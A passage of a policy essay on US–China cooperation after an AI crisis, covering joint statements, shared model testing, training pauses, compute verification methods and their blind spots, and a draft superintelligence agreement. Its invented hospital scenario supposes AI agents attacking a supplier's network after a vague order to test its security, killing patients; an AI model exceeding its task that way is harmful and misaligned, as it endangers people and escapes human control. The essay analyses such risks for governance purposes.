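| Joint statement | Any grave incident, before anyone knows the cause | To preserve evidence and withhold blame until a set date | Agreed wording in both languages |
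| Shared testing | Signs that models in both countries would do the same thing | To run one test on both countries' models within 30 days | A test design, secure computers and named institutes |
| Limit on one use | Harm or a near-miss from a particular kind of system | To keep AI out of that role, or to require a human check | Definitions that engineers and soldiers can apply |
| Pause on large training runs | Evidence that the danger grows with scale and nobody can fix it | To start no run above a set size for six months | A list of large data centres, inspectors and terms for ending the pause |

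A useful limit could be very narrow, as one case shows. In spring 2026 an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), which relies on CNN's reporting. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless.

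The Pentagon did not comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it was unaware of the matter. Huxiu points out that the New York talks on the incident channel began two days after CNN published the story. But Bessent had offered to discuss shared risks before then, so the story cannot have prompted his offer.

A simple rule for such cases could bar each military from boarding or firing on the other country's vessels until a person has checked the original sources behind any AI-written report. It would cover far more real danger than the Lima statement on nuclear launches, but each country would have trouble knowing whether the other's analysts followed it.

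A pause needs the most drafting, because the two governments have to settle what happens to half-finished training runs and how the pause ends. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that spelled out conditions for ending the whole treaty. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies would spend the pause preparing to race when it expired. A panel of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might resent losing control of the decision. Finke combines the two by proposing a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limit.

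Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one.

Governments can do some of this alone. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines the US government taking over AGI development. The project would develop ways to verify international agreements and define the risk levels at which work must stop. A geopolitics division would write plans for crises such as a rival's threat of military action. The plans would be useful even if companies kept control of development, because a president would find it hard to offer Beijing a halt to training runs without having rehearsed one at home.

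### How each side could check a pause

Countries need less trust in each other to hold back if they can detect violations quickly, so a pause is only as reliable as its verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that known data centres are being used as their owners declare, and that nobody is running undeclared ones.

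| Method | How ready it is | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from factory to data centre | Partly ready, with software location checks possible soon | Chips sold before tracking began, and what any chip is computing |
| Inspecting data centres | Ready | Undeclared sites, and what the chips are computing |
| Monitoring computing use | Crude versions are ready; versions that could resist a determined state need years | Disguised training, or training spread over many small sites |
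| Satellites and electricity records | Ready for large sites | Small or well-hidden sites |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Ready | A small and loyal team |

Chip tracking is feasible because few companies make advanced chips. Trusted servers can check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

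Older chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI traces 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Working from these figures in *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for.

Inspection needs no new technology, but people can fool inspectors. American prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro smuggled servers to China and put non-working replicas with false labels in their place. One allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend testing whether machines work, and warn that AI could fake the video in a remote inspection. They see export enforcement as a way to try out methods that a later agreement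 might use.

Monitoring what chips are doing is the least mature part. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy when the data centre's owner cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who is trying to hide the training. Training also increasingly involves a model generating many attempts at a task, which can look like ordinary use by customers. Meters built into chips might solve this problem, but Ansari cites estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

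Scher and Thiergart (2024) agree in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most verification methods need years of research, but they think physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Each country would have to let the other's inspectors into sites in places such as Texas and Inner Mongolia, and neither government has shown any sign of allowing this.

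Whether hidden data centres would ruin a pause depends on where the two sides set the limit. The usual unit of data-centre size is Nvidia's H100 chip, which can carry out about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in training if it runs at 40% of its peak speed. The table combines that figure with Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on detection.

| Hidden site | Chance of finding it | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations | Total in six months |
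|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | Poor, since its cooling resembles a hotel's or a hospital's | 29 days | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 10,000 H100s | Good from satellites, unless the owner disguises it | 3 days | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| 100,000 H100s | Hard to hide, though not impossible | 7 hours | 6 × 10²⁶ |

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. A cheater with 10,000 hidden chips could do only about an eighth of that during a six-month pause, so existing methods could probably verify a short pause on the largest training runs if both sides allow inspections. They probably couldn't verify a permanent limit of 10²⁴ calculations, because a site too small to find could exceed it within a month. Better algorithms will make this problem worse by getting more capability out of each calculation.

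### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The strongest terms drafted so far come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China that could last decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

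Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. By the arithmetic above, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the upper limit. The draft would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier. Members would pressure countries that stayed out, starting with measures such as sanctions, and would disrupt their projects if necessary.

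Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has serious drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and the controls could help authoritarian governments. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. A government that thinks the chance is far lower, or that companies will solve alignment as they go, has little reason to accept them.

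Critics who share the fear can still object to the draft's design. Its upper limit is below the computing power used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, so it would ban new training runs of a size that companies could already manage then. The draft also depends on finding small hidden sites, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider the weakest part of any such scheme. Spy agencies might be better at finding them than public methods are, but nobody outside the agencies knows. "Disrupting" a project in a nuclear-armed country that refused to join could also start a war.

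Beijing would also object, because equal limits on training would leave the United States with several times as many chips for running existing models. MacCarthy and Schonander, who consider even red lines premature, would probably expect a draft like this to end the talks.

The full agreement is therefore a poor candidate for the first months after a shock, unless the shock is enormous. Its parts are more useful. Scher and colleagues include a version that builds up in stages, and negotiators could borrow its definitions for a six-month pause, much as the experts in 1986 borrowed from the IAEA's guidelines. Unlike those guidelines, which came from an intergovernmental agency, this text has not been endorsed by any government.

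### An invented case, from day 0 to day 180

Suppose computers fail at 23 hospitals in Malaysia. Laboratories cannot release results, ambulances go to the wrong places, and 40 people die within days. Malaysian investigators find an AI agent still moving through the network of the company that supplies the hospitals' software. The agent uses a retrained Chinese open-weight model and runs on servers in Singapore. The servers belong to an American company, whose customer gave a false name.

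| Days | What is new | What officials must decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | The agent is still active | Whether to send a warning before knowing whose agent it is |
| 3–14 | The death toll and the name of the model | Who leads the investigation, and what to say in public |
| 15–45 | Investigators recover a copy of the agent | Whether both countries will run the same test |
| 46–90 | Test results | Whose records to open |
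| 91–150 | A probable cause | Whether to limit one use, pause training, or do neither |
| 151–180 | The news has moved on | Who will pay for the work and when to review it |

On day 0 the American company wants to shut down its servers. That would stop the agent but erase the servers' working memory, which may contain the agent's instructions. It would be better to disconnect the servers, copy the memory and then shut them down, and somebody has to order this within hours. Both governments should also use the incident channel immediately, even though 40 deaths might fall below some legal thresholds for a catastrophe.

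The first quarrel will probably start around day 4, when a security company names the model used in the attack. American newspapers report that Chinese AI has killed 40 people, and senators demand a ban. The Chinese government replies that the attack came from American servers. Both statements are true, and after a week of these accusations neither government could easily cooperate without seeming to accept blame.

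A joint statement drafted in advance could prevent that. It would mention the model and the servers in the same sentence, name Malaysia as the leader of the investigation, and promise that no finding on responsibility will come before day 45. Huxiu describes a dispute about the incident channel over who decides whether a threat is serious. Having a third country in charge also helps with that dispute, because Malaysia has already made the decision in this case.

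By day 45, an American institute and a Chinese one have each tested ten models, five from each country, in a copy of the hospital network. If only the retrained model attacks, the case looks like misuse, and the remedy is mostly police work and control over access. If seven of the ten, including models from both countries, attack after receiving a vague order to test a supplier's security, the problem is misalignment, and neither side can blame it on the other's engineering.

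The second quarrel could come around day 70. Investigators want the American company's customer records and the Chinese developer's training and testing records. Each government suspects the other of using the deaths as a pretext for spying. Beijing then offers the developer's records in return for looser chip controls, Washington refuses, and the talks turn into another trade dispute.

To avoid this, the two governments would need to agree in advance on which records to hand over after a fatal incident. Both would give them to Malaysian investigators on the same day. They would also have to keep chip controls out of the agreement, as MacCarthy and Schonander advise. Huxiu reports that the American trade representative insisted on this in September.

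By day 120, the evidence would support a limit on one use of AI. Both countries could require companies to keep agents with hacking tools inside sealed networks, with a named person able to stop the agents. The evidence would support a pause only if the largest models had behaved worst and their developers had no fix. Even then, the two sides would have about two months to arrange inspections they have never tried, so a pause would probably fail unless they had prepared for it before day 0.

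A realistic goal for day 180 would be one published text on agents with hacking tools, a budget for repeating the test every three months, and a date for reviewing the results. If the governments had only a joint statement by then, they would probably never get much further without another disaster.

### Signs that a shift is real

Governments can announce cooperation without changing anything, so the useful signs are those that would be awkward or expensive to fake. The table uses December 2027 as the deadline.

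| Sign | What it would look like by December 2027 | What could be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching texts | Both governments publish the same definition of an incident | Two summaries that share a phrase |
| Money and staff | Each capital has a named office that answers at all hours and has its own budget | Trade officials adding AI to their agenda |
| Costly acts | A company delays a model because of a joint test | A promise to do what both sides already do |
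| A change of leaders | The same working group meets under new officials | New officials reaffirm the promise but hold no meetings |
| A crisis over Taiwan | Both sides keep answering test messages during it | A year without a crisis |

The September texts were fairly similar, but the two sides' accounts of the Shenzhen summit were not. It would be a good early sign if China published, in its own words, the understanding on military AI that Bessent described.

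Whether the incident channel will have staff should become clear soon, because the next American budget request, due in early 2027, could include money for it. For comparison, Avellar and Grunewald note that the administration requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027 for the agency that enforces export controls. China publishes less about its budgets, so the equivalent sign there would be a notice naming the responsible ministry and a contact point like those the 1986 convention requires.

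Acts that require sacrifice are the best evidence of a government's commitment, because a government that only wants good publicity will avoid them. Either government could report a serious incident that nobody outside had noticed, or let the other's scientists test a model before its release. A pause by a company that was already behind schedule would prove little.

A change of leader may not come within the year, since Trump's term runs until January 2029 and Xi could stay on after the Communist Party's congress in autumn 2027. That congress will still replace many senior officials, and a new US Congress takes office in January 2027. The 2015 promise formally survived a change of president, so a better sign that an agreement is holding would be that working meetings continue after the people who arranged them have left.

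Taiwan would be the hardest test of an AI agreement, because China has often cut contacts with the United States over it. If Beijing held large exercises around the island after an American arms sale, it would probably cancel military talks first. If an AI channel still carried a routine message that week, it would have proved more durable than most earlier arrangements between the two countries.
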